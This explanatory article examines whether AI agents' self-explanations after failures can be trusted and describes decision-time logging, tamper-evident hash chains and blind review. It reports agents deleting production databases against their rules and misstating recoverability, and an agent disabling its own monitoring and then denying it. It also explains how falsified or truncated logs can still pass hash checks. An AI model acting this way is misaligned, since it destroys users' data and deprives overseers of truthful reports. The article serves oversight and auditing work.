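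The agent used that token to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, a unit of storage that held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation. When customers of the car rental firms arrived to collect vehicles the next morning, a Saturday, the firms had no record of their bookings.

Crane paraphrases his question to the agent (he asked "why it did it") but prints the answer in full. The answer opens with an obscene rule against guessing, written in capitals, and continues, "and that's exactly what I did." The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted a second rule, against destructive commands the user had not requested, and concluded, "I violated every principle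 I was given".

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Abdelwahab, confirms that the company received an authenticated request to delete the volume and carried it out at once, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. It corrects the story on one point, saying that Railway also kept backups at another site and that the way the deletion worked only made the backups look unavailable. On April 27 Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported the recovery and noted that the publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

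So there is no serious doubt about what the agent did. Its reasons are less certain, and its answer mixes three kinds of statement that need different evidence.

The agent's quotations from the rules are easy to check. Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, and an agent with those rules in its context can copy them. But the second rule, as quoted, forbids destructive *git* commands. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a volume on Railway is not a git command. The agent applied the rule anyway, arguing that its action was "far worse than a force push", one of the rule's examples. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent made the argument after the damage, and it doesn't show that the agent considered the rule when it acted and disregarded it. Fischhoff's students gave a fact about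 the Gurkha war more weight when they knew the ending it fitted, and the agent may likewise have given the git rule more weight because it knew about the damage.

In principle, someone could also check the agent's list of omissions against a session log, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume. But even if every item is true, the agent may have selected them based on the outcome. An agent leaves countless checks undone before any command, and this answer lists the ones that would have prevented this particular accident. If the deletion had gone wrong in some other way, the agent could have produced an equally accurate list of different omissions.

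By saying "I guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging, the agent reported a belief held at the time. It may have held that belief, or it may never have considered where the volume belonged and only described this as a mistaken guess once it knew that the deletion had reached production. A reasoning trace written before the command might show which happened, but Crane's post includes none. Crane writes that the agent decided to "fix" the mismatch, but he puts the word in quotation marks and the agent used it too, so his account may not be independent evidence of the motive.

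### How the confessions travelled

Crane treated the answer as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing" and using it as evidence that Cursor's safeguards had failed. Abdelwahab, for Railway, wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". Railway's servers had received a command that contained no reasons, so Abdelwahab must have inferred this or repeated what others had said. Both parties also had an interest in the story, since Crane was blaming two suppliers and Railway was explaining why a customer's agent had been able to bypass its protections.

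Journalists, who had less at stake, often did the same. BGR's headline, *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked*, presents panic as the cause of the deletion, though that is the part of the Replit agent's account that is hardest to check. Live Science's headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, quotes the PocketOS agent's most sweeping sentence. SaaStr, which by then had good reason to be wary of the Replit agent, puts "panicked" in quotation marks but still presents panic as the trigger for the destructive commands.

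The false claim about the rollback also spread. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the "AI's own logs" had confirmed an irreversible deletion, though Lemkin had shared screenshots of a chat rather than logs. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* said that the agent had deleted the work "irrevocably". The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), gives "permanent data loss" as part of its reason for classifying the case. An AI system generated that text, and anyone who counts incidents from the database will repeat the error.

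ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported that Cursor "swore" when Crane asked it to explain its actions. But as Gizmodo noticed, the swearing was apparently in an instruction that the agent had received and was quoting. Readers who expect a confession can mistake someone else's words for the agent's own remorse or temper.

Many people did not believe the explanation. One Tom's Hardware reader asked how an AI could panic at all, and another replied that a model asked for its reasoning will produce an excuse common enough in its training text to be plausible. The Stack mocked Lemkin for accepting the claim about the rollback when Replit's own quick-start guide said that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database and found out that it was wrong. These reactions show that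 some readers, including people with technical knowledge and money at risk, take such explanations at face value, but they don't show what proportion of readers do.

### How much a confession is worth

Benj Edwards's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (Ars Technica, August 2025) is the best-known argument against relying on these accounts, and it uses the Replit case as an example. Edwards argues that a language model has no reliable knowledge of how it works or of the software around it. When asked about an error, it produces text that suits the question, so a worried user who asks whether it has just destroyed everything is likely to be told that it has.

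The first half of this argument now needs qualification. Lindsey's experiments suggest that some Claude models have limited access to what they were about to write, and an agent with its earlier reasoning in context can read it. Neither means that an agent can reliably report what caused its behaviour. The evidence supports the second half better. Some models in Wang, Chen and colleagues' board-game experiment invented violations after being told to expect failures, and GPT-5.1 nearly always blamed the agent for ambiguous failures involving a user.

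If an agent readily blames itself after any disaster, its confession is weak evidence of what it did. Suppose that, after serious damage, an agent says "I didn't check" in 95% of the cases where it hadn't checked and in 80% of the cases where it had. An investigator who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only about 54% confident, after reading the confession, that the agent hadn't checked (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). If agents that had checked said this only 10% of the time, the figure would be about 90%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for either agent. But they show why the frankness of a confession, which impressed so many readers, is a poor guide to its value as evidence.

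Measuring such rates would require knowing what agents say when things go well, which the published cases don't show. Suppose the volume at PocketOS had belonged only to staging. The same agent, using the same token and command, might have reported that it had removed a faulty volume and fixed the credential problem, or it might equally have admitted that it had acted without permission. Crane would probably never have asked, and if he had, he would be unlikely to have published the reply. Agents' accounts become public after failures, and mostly when the explanations are quotable, so a hundred more would have the same gap.

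So neither case can be called hindsight contamination, though both look like it. The agents may have given bad explanations that they would have given even without knowing the outcome. Some of what they said may also be a justified response to the outcome. For instance, if the PocketOS agent had lost its earlier reasoning, the fact that the deletion reached production would be a legitimate clue that it hadn't checked where the volume belonged.

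An agent's explanation can be unreliable and still show an investigator where to look. The Replit agent correctly reported that it had deleted production data. The PocketOS agent named the rules it was operating under, and Crane could compare them with the originals. Its explanation also raised the question of whether two environments shared a volume, which someone can check in Railway's configuration without trusting the agent. Edwards's argument is a reason not to accept an agent's answer as true, but an investigator can still treat each sentence as a lead to follow up. Even the Replit agent's claim about the rollback was useful in this limited sense, because Lemkin could test it by trying to restore the data.

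The leads were incomplete, however, and in both cases they pointed mainly at the agent. In the PocketOS confession, the agent did not mention the token, without which there would have been no deletion. It also did not mention that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the interface it had used allowed none. Railway has since extended the delay to both and has said that it will make the reach of each token clearer. At Replit, Masad's main remedy was to separate the development database from the production one, which the agent's statement about panic would not have led anyone to do. An investigator who relied only on the confession would have found a careless agent but missed the arrangement that let its carelessness do so much damage.

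Crane's question, "Why did you do it?", may be partly to blame because it invited the agent to explain its own conduct. If Crane had asked "What did you run, with which credentials, and what came back?", the agent would have drawn on the tool calls in its context, and each part of its answer could have been checked against a log. Its stated motive could, at best, have been compared with reasoning saved before the command ran.

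### A denial instead of a confession

Agents also err in the opposite direction, by denying what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring component during a routine job and then falsely told its user that it hadn't (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Hindsight need not have played any part in this denial, so it doesn't necessarily belong with the confessions as an account distorted by later events.

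The agent misreported what it did, not why, and it could have done so without knowing of any consequences. It may have lost the relevant step when the software shortened its context, much as the agent in Waites's trial denied a compaction that had taken place. It may have misunderstood which component the user meant. Training may have taught it to report that a job had gone to plan, or it may have been concealing something. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour yet.

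The user's reaction could still affect the agent's report. If the agent admits removing the monitor when asked neutrally, and denies it only when the user sounds alarmed, then something that happened after the action is shaping the report. Testing this would require asking different questions in copies of the same session. Showing that the denial was false is much easier, because anyone can check whether the monitor is in the code.

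## Recording reasoning before the outcome is known

To check an agent's stated motive, an operator needs a record of its reasoning made before the outcome was known. Knowledge of the outcome may influence records written later, and a study of medical records gives some idea of how large this effect could be.

Researchers often build tests for diagnostic AI from hospital notes that doctors finished after they knew the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* compared several versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases. Four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters chose each diagnosis from 50 groups. They got 25.4% of cases right when given a record of what staff knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% when given the kind of summary benchmarks use, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge summary.

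Filtering out texts that name the diagnosis, as test builders already do, doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers deleted diagnostic terms from every version, accuracy fell by about four points throughout, and the later texts still led by 14.8 and 20.3 points. Other words, such as "melena" (black stool that suggests bleeding in the gut), still pointed to the answer. Writing style explained little, since rewriting the arrival record as a narrative added only 1.5 points. In a repeat with 1,091 other patients, the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points.

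These gaps are an upper bound on hindsight, because the later texts also contain things that doctors could have known at the time. The database has no notes from the emergency doctor's first conversation with the patient. If the patient mentioned black stools then, the word "melena" in the discharge summary isn't hindsight, but it still widens the gap. The bound is also a little uncertain, because the researchers had to take each patient's earlier medical history from the discharge summary, which may have introduced some hindsight into the arrival version too.

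The study measured how much a text reveals about a diagnosis, and no model in it explained its own actions. But it suggests that deleting every mention of a result may not remove the result's influence.

### Four kinds of log

The simplest log holds only actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a detailed version with eight fields for each action: the proposed call, the rules checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources used, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the work. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning traces differ between models and versions, they raise concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and a provider's contract may forbid storing them.

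For last night's export, this log would show the call to tool A and the timeout. It would also hold a fingerprint of the reliability log if the agent had fetched that file. The fingerprint would let the operator reject a claim that the agent never opened the file, but not a claim that it opened the file and then chose tool A out of habit.

An operator can record an agent's reasons by asking for a rationale after it acts. This takes little effort and works even when the provider hides the model's reasoning. If the operator asks between the call and the timeout, the agent knows its choice but not the result, so its answer may be a post-hoc rationalization but can't be contaminated by hindsight. After the timeout, it could be both. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, describe an agent's stated reasoning and confidence as "a claim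 to test, not a record".

An operator who saves the reasoning trace doesn't have to ask the agent for its reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to log traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, along with inputs, tool calls and outcomes. The export agent's trace contains its note that A has the better record. But a trace is free text, so it may omit what the operator later wants to know. The agent could name the better tool without writing down how likely it thought a failure was.

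Some designs therefore make the agent fill in particular fields before it acts, including the options it rejected. *Brain API* (2026) compared such a record with an ordinary admission log, which stores one proposed action and whether the software accepted it. The comparison used six questions an auditor might ask, such as what else the system had considered and whether someone could reconstruct the decision from the record. On average, an auditor could answer all six from the fuller record and two from the log. This result partly reflects the paper's own choice of questions and fields. The paper's system also picks the highest-ranked option its rules allow, which anyone can recompute, but nobody can recompute a language model's choice from its written reasons alone.

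A forecast can be another required field. *TRACE* (2026) gives a forecast its own record, separate from the decision to act on it. In its flood rescue example, before anyone sends a boat, the software records the prediction that a channel is passable and that the boat will arrive in time. A number works better than a phrase, because "a 15% chance of failure" is much harder to reinterpret than "A should work." That phrase fits almost any result, and the agent could later read it as confidence or as doubt.

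If a form requires an agent to list options, the agent may invent some to complete it, and asking for a forecast may change what the agent chooses. An operator can check whether the form changes the agent's choices by running the same decisions with and without it and comparing the actions.

Here is what each kind of log would preserve about the export:

| Design | What the log holds | What the operator still can't tell |
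|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The call to A and the timeout | Whether the agent compared the tools |
| Rationale requested after the timeout | The same, plus a reason written with the failure in view | Whether the agent would have given that reason the night before |
| Reasoning trace | The actions, plus the note that A has the better record | How likely the agent thought a failure was, unless it happened to write this down |
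| Trace, options and forecast | All of the above except the later rationale, plus B as the rejected option and a 15% forecast of failure | Whether the comparison produced the choice |

### What a full record contains

A full decision-time record for the export would contain these fields:

| Field | Entry for last night's export |
|---|---|
| Identity | A unique number and the time of writing |
| System | The versions of the model, its instructions and its tools |
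| Task | Export the day's sales data |
| Inputs | A copy of the reliability log, and the time it became available |
| Options | Tools A and B, and the reason for rejecting B |
| Reasoning trace | The full text, or a note that it is a summary or missing |
| Forecast | A 15% chance that A fails, and 40% that B would |
| Rules and objections | The rules in force, any approval, and any warnings or dissent |
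| Action | The exact call to A |

The field for objections is useful when several agents discuss a decision. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a record that preserves risk concerns and dissenting views raised before the action. Without such a record, people could easily forget a mild objection after a success, or remember it as a clear warning after a failure.

The arrival times of inputs matter for a similar reason. Ren and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent receives an altered headline on the first day and buys shares on the third and fifth days because of it. When the trade loses money, a reviewer needs to see the headline the agent read and when it arrived, because the original news feed doesn't contain the altered version. The survey found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

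The software should copy the inputs into the record, not just link to them. If the record only links to the live reliability log, an operator who opens the log in the morning will find 201 runs of tool A, the last one a failure, although the agent saw 200. One extra run changes little, but the log could also have gained a warning about tool A overnight, and the operator would think the agent had ignored it.

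### Saving the record before the action

The safest time to write the record is before the action can have any effect. For the export, the steps would be:

1. The agent proposes a call to tool A.
2. The software around the agent writes the record to storage.
3. The storage confirms that the record is on disk.
4. The software releases the call.
5. When the result arrives, the software stores it in a separate entry.

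The third step is easy to get wrong. A database can run faster if it reports success before the data reach the disk, but a crash in the next few hundred milliseconds can lose a record that the database has already reported as saved. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an agent that refunds $450 just before the database crashes. After the restart, an auditor finds no trace of who authorised the refund.

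Shaw tested a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may go ahead and records each decision before answering. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system, or filled its storage. The service never returned a decision that was missing from its records. When Shaw switched the database to a faster setting, crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The records held decisions about tool calls, not an agent's reasons, but saving the record before responding would also protect a reasoning trace.

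The operator also has to decide what the software should do if it can't save the record. The software in Shaw's study can either refuse the call or let it run and store a marker showing that the call has no recorded decision. Refusal makes sense for a command that deletes data. For a nightly export, skipping the run may do more harm than leaving the decision unrecorded, and people who see the marker would at least know that any explanation was written later.

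Writing the record first also means that some records describe actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, the service recorded 287 decisions that it never returned, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second time limit. An entry therefore shows only that the agent proposed a call and the service decided on it. To find out whether the call ran, a reader needs the separate entry for its result.

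### Hash chains and outside timestamps

An agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete its own record. When the PocketOS agent deleted a volume, it would also have deleted any decision records stored there. Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. It protects the record only if the agent has no credentials that can override that restriction.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a small change to the text should produce a different number. In a chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

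h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Shaw and Bindschaedler and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody has found a practical way to create two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose each entry is a three-digit number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 100, the chain for the export is:

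| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliability log and options | 412 | 31 × 100 + 412 = 3,512 | 512 |
| 2. Reasoning trace and forecast | 658 | 31 × 512 + 658 = 16,530 | 530 |
| 3. Call to tool A | 207 | 31 × 530 + 207 = 16,637 | 637 |

After the timeout, someone adds a warning about tool A to the reasoning trace, which changes the second number from 658 to 659. The second hash should now be 531, but the stored hash is 530, so the check fails. Someone with full access could recalculate the second hash and all later ones. The chain would then end in 668 instead of 637 and pass every internal check. Only a person who had kept a copy of 637 elsewhere could detect the change.

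Removing the newest entry is even easier. Without the third entry, the chain ends at 530 and is still valid, so the chains in Shaw's test of the faster setting passed verification even though decisions were missing. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar chain for agents' tool calls and warns that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a complete rewrite.

Sending the hash to an outside party also establishes when the record existed. If a timestamping service receives the hash 637 at 2:00 a.m. and the call times out at 2:03, the operator can later show that the trace predates the failure. The service never needs to see the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. Companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public log of hashes, while a public blockchain is for parties that have not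 agreed on anyone to trust.

Detecting hindsight depends most on getting the timestamp before the outcome. Bindschaedler and colleagues price their blockchain method at $2.30 for 100,000 events, with one timestamp for every 100 events. An agent that wrote three entries a night would take more than a month to fill a batch, and by then the operator would know how almost all of the exports in those entries had turned out. At the same price, a single timestamp costs about a quarter of a cent, so one every night would cost less than a dollar a year.

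### Keeping later comments separate

People and agents can add comments after they know the result in a second stream, where each comment has its own timestamp and cites the hash of the entry it concerns. *TRACE* handles new evidence in a similar way, by creating a revision and leaving the earlier version in place. In the flood example, rescuers take a different route, but the original forecast about the first channel stays in the record.

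For the export, the second stream might contain the timeout at 2:03 a.m. and the agent's claim at 9:10 that it chose A out of habit. Both would cite the second entry, which still contains the agent's comparison of the two tools. When the software compacts the conversation, it can put "A timed out" in this stream without changing the summary of the night's reasoning. Keeping the streams separate also lets an operator show a reviewer the decision without its result.

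Even accurate corrections belong in the second stream. If the agent finds in the morning that it overlooked a maintenance notice, it can add a comment there saying so. Inserting the notice into the old trace would make it look as if the agent had seen the notice and gone ahead anyway.

### What a seal cannot prove

A hash chain and an early timestamp can prove that a text existed before the outcome and has not changed since, but not that it was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the coding agent aider by making its software falsify the record during the run. The software omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and its own hash chain verified in all 28.

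Records can also lose information without tampering. SWE-agent, a research tool for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, tool calls were missing from 19 of 28 records. If the export agent had first proposed both tools and then only tool A, such a log would contain no sign that it had proposed B.

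Dai and colleagues detected these gaps by keeping a second log, outside the agent's software, of what passed between that software and the model. By comparing the two logs, they caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, also distinguishes a log that nobody has altered from a log that contains everything. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. The log passes every check because the checks cover only the entries it contains. For an export, the company's own servers would usually show which calls went out. The reasoning trace is harder to corroborate than the action because only the provider or a log kept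 outside the agent's software could confirm what the model wrote.

Even a complete and genuine record may contain reasons that did not lead to the action. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, simulated groups of agents that had to escalate or dismiss security alerts. For each alert, the model wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The software then drew the final decision at random, with probabilities based on how likely the model had been to give each answer. If the decision contradicted the reason, the software discarded the reason and, in some cases, asked the model for a new one that fitted the decision.

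In the runs where agents could see each other's reasons, 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions contradicted the original reason. The software replaced the reason in 11.0% of all decisions and left it blank in 16.2%. Magistrali and Shani describe the replacements as "post hoc justifications". The 11.0% results from how they drew the decisions, so it is not an estimate for ordinary agents.

These replacement reasons would have passed a check for hindsight, because the model wrote them before anyone could learn whether dismissing the alert had been a mistake. An outside timestamp would have confirmed this. But the model wrote them after the decision, so they could not have caused it. Any software that asks for new explanations until one matches the action would create the same problem. Such software should keep every discarded explanation and mark the replacements.

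A trace written before the choice avoids hindsight, but it may still leave out what drove the choice, as tests that add a cue to the prompt have found. The record also contains the exact inputs and the model version, which an operator needs to rerun the decision. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the rerun will test a different one.

### Hidden reasoning, private data and cost

Operators can save only the reasoning they receive, which for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is at most a summary. A summary saved before the timeout can't contain hindsight about the timeout, but it may leave out the comparison of the two tools, so the record should label it as a summary. An operator who receives no readable reasoning can still ask the agent to write down its options and forecast before the call. This text may not match the hidden reasoning, but the timeout can't have influenced it.

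Software should save each part of the record as it appears. The trace or the reliability log may already be gone if the software waits until the end of the run to copy the conversation.

Reasoning traces can also contain customers' names, passwords and confidential documents. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that keeping a complete transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe", and proposes storing categories, reason codes and hashes instead. For the export, this might mean storing a code for "better past reliability" and a hash of the trace. But a fixed list of codes covers only the reasons its designers thought of, and the hash can confirm that a copy of the trace is genuine only if someone has kept one.

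Encryption lets operators keep the text and limit who can read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three. In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes, so auditors can still verify the chain. They can then confirm that the agent made a decision but can no longer read the recorded reasoning, so operators should keep the text for as long as someone might ask for an explanation.

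Sealing a record adds little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. Waiting for the database to save each entry takes longer. In Shaw's tests on a laptop, this wait took up about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer's agents could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. A company with thousands of busy agents might reach this limit, but a nightly export would not. A trace of 20,000 tokens would need roughly 80 kilobytes, over 150 times as much as the seal, but that is still little storage for one decision a night.

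### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but does not explicitly require them to include reasoning. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, identify substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets more specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

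These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, set new starting dates but did not amend Article 12. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

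A nightly sales export would probably not count as high-risk. Zhao notes that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. According to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. A rejected job applicant might ask for an explanation later than that.

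Two technical standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, could add more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that both support Article 12 and that neither was final in June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says that ISO/IEC 24970 covers requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Zhao reports that it entered stage 50.20, the vote on the final draft, on August 28. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists May 30, 2027 as the European standard's planned publication date. Neither public description mentions reasoning, though the final texts could.

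Developers can also use the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. Ren and colleagues say that its conventions for generative AI standardise records of agents' steps and tool calls, but not details such as when an input became available or the intent behind a trade. The conventions are voluntary, so they don't oblige anyone to keep records of reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that monitoring tools of this kind are designed for logs that their operator can change, so developers would have to get a hash chain and outside timestamps from somewhere else. The Singapore Consensus is more explicit than any of these about keeping reasoning traces, but it is only advice.

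## Reviewing a decision without being swayed by its outcome

Knowing how last night's export turned out can lead an operator to misread even a complete record of it, much as knowing the ending changed how Fischhoff's students read the Gurkha passage. Warnings about hindsight hardly helped the mock judges in the flood case, so it is safer for reviewers to judge a decision before they learn its outcome.

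### Judge first, then reveal

A review of this kind has six steps:

1. A program, or a person who will not judge the decision, prepares a file from the decision-time record. It leaves out the outcome and all later comments.
2. The reviewer reads the inputs and the options, then writes down which tool they would have chosen and how likely it was to fail.
3. The reviewer reads the agent's reasoning trace, rates the decision, gives reasons and states how confident they are.
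4. The software timestamps this judgment and locks it.
5. The software reveals the outcome.
6. The reviewer may add a second judgment, with a reason for each change, but can't edit the first.

For the export, a reviewer might write, "Sound choice, high confidence, about a 15% risk of failure." If the export then fails because of an accidental timeout, the reviewer has no reason to revise this. An error message showing that the vendor withdrew tool A last week might justify a revision if it leads the reviewer to a notice that the agent could have read. A reviewer who changes the assessment should cite something that was already true when the agent chose, not just the failure.

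Hiding the result achieves little if the company reviews only failures, because a reviewer can infer from the request that the run failed. If half the files come from failed runs and half from successful ones, the request doesn't indicate which result occurred.

In step 2, the reviewer reads the log before the trace because the trace contains the agent's arguments for its choice, which could persuade the reviewer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a similar rule for forensic experts, who should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

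### The precedent in forensic science

The closest tested precedent is sequential unmasking, a method for fingerprint examiners, who compare a mark from a crime scene with a clear print from a known person. Seeing the clear print may lead an examiner to find its features in a smudged mark, so examiners document the mark before they see the print and record any changes they make afterwards.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) pointed out in *Context Management Toolbox* that recording a change doesn't stop bias from causing it. They proposed limiting revisions, for instance by letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. They also wanted examiners to state their confidence before seeing the print. A laboratory could then forbid any change to a high-confidence judgment, or have a second examiner review the change blind.

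In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) gave each of 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints. Their software showed the known print only after the examiner had marked up the unknown one. Examiners then revised their markup by adding or deleting minutiae (the points where ridges end or split) in 90.3% of the matches they declared. Most of these changes did no harm, since the study recorded only one false match, but in that case the examiner had added almost all of the matching points after seeing the known print.

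After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven original points to fit Mayfield's print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later emphasized working in a fixed order partly in response to this error.

The 2014 study shows that saving a first version exposes later changes, but it can't show that the order of work prevents mistakes, because all of the examiners worked in the same order. In the export case, a saved first review would likewise reveal whether the reviewer found "warning signs" in the log only after hearing of the timeout.

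Preventing reviewers from changing their first judgment may not keep their second one free of bias. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people involved in death investigations the autopsy photographs from four shootings. Either before or after the photographs, participants also received background information that pointed to suicide or to homicide. They gave a verdict at each stage and could not go back.

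Among participants who saw the photographs first and then the suicide background, homicide verdicts fell from 66 to 5 and suicide verdicts rose from 18 to 94. Across both kinds of background, the study's counts imply that final verdicts matched the background 74% of the time when it came last and 52% when it came first. Many participants skipped questions, so the comparison is less certain. Classifying a death also often requires background, so many of these changes may have been justified. Still, anyone who wants an assessment uninfluenced by the outcome should use the first, locked judgment and treat the second as a separate document.

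A second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict either. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion.

### Comparing an explanation with the record

Reviewers may also have to assess an explanation that the agent gave after the timeout. They can start by splitting it into separate claims and checking each one against the record. For example, the agent might say, "I chose A out of habit and didn't compare the tools." The trace contains the comparison, so it contradicts the second claim. Habit doesn't appear in the trace, but traces often omit real influences, so this neither confirms nor refutes the first claim. Reviewers should therefore mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent, and not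 count an absent claim as false.

### Asking a fresh session

The reviewer can also have the model explain the decision without seeing the outcome. The software restores the transcript up to the call to tool A, opens a new session of the same model and asks, "Why did you choose A?" This applies the no-outcome condition of the outcome-swap test to a real decision. If the model cites the success rates in ten such sessions but cites habit in ten sessions that include the timeout, the timeout has probably changed the explanation. The explanations given without the outcome may still be wrong about what produced the choice.

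It might seem simpler to tell the original session to answer as if it didn't know. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested that shortcut with race and gender instead of outcomes. They gave two older models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender. They also gave them versions without those details. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers with the details and its truly blind answers, measured in log odds, where 1.34 means that the odds of "yes" changed nearly fourfold:

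| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers, the ones they gave without the information, although some instructions reduced the average preference for particular groups. The models could not reproduce their blind answers. When Christian and Mazor instead gave a model the answer of a copy that had not seen the information, the model usually adopted it, and its final answers were closer to the blind ones than with no intervention.

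The models did not always adopt the blinded copy's verdict. In disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted it in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and in 76% when it didn't. An operator should therefore read the fresh session's explanation directly rather than ask the original session to report it.

The software, rather than the agent, should also do the blinding. When the models were told to ignore race and gender and then wrote their own redacted prompts, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of them and Qwen in 78%. An agent that prepared its own blind file might likewise reveal the outcome by writing "the failed export" without noticing. The software can instead cut the transcript at the call, which removes everything that came later.

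### Dating each claim

An explanation may rely on a fact that nobody could have known at the time. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* offers a way to find such facts in the rationales that models give for forecasts about past events. The method splits a rationale into single claims and asks when each claim, c, first became knowable:

ℓ(c) = 1 if τ(c) > t, and 0 otherwise

Here τ(c) is the earliest date on which someone could have verified the claim, and t is the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting. τ(c) may differ from the date in the claim. For example, a basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season became knowable only in April 2019, when the season's statistics were final. A vague date such as "2023" counts as December 31, 2023. Claims that state the outcome or its consequences always have a τ(c) after t, and definitions and lasting background facts never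 do, so only dated events, measurements and publications require a search.

Some late claims matter more than others, so the method also estimates each claim's influence on the forecast with a Shapley value, φ. This is the average change in the forecast when the claim joins the others, taken over every order in which they could arrive. The weighted share of late information is

Σ |φᵢ| · ℓ(cᵢ) / Σ |φᵢ|

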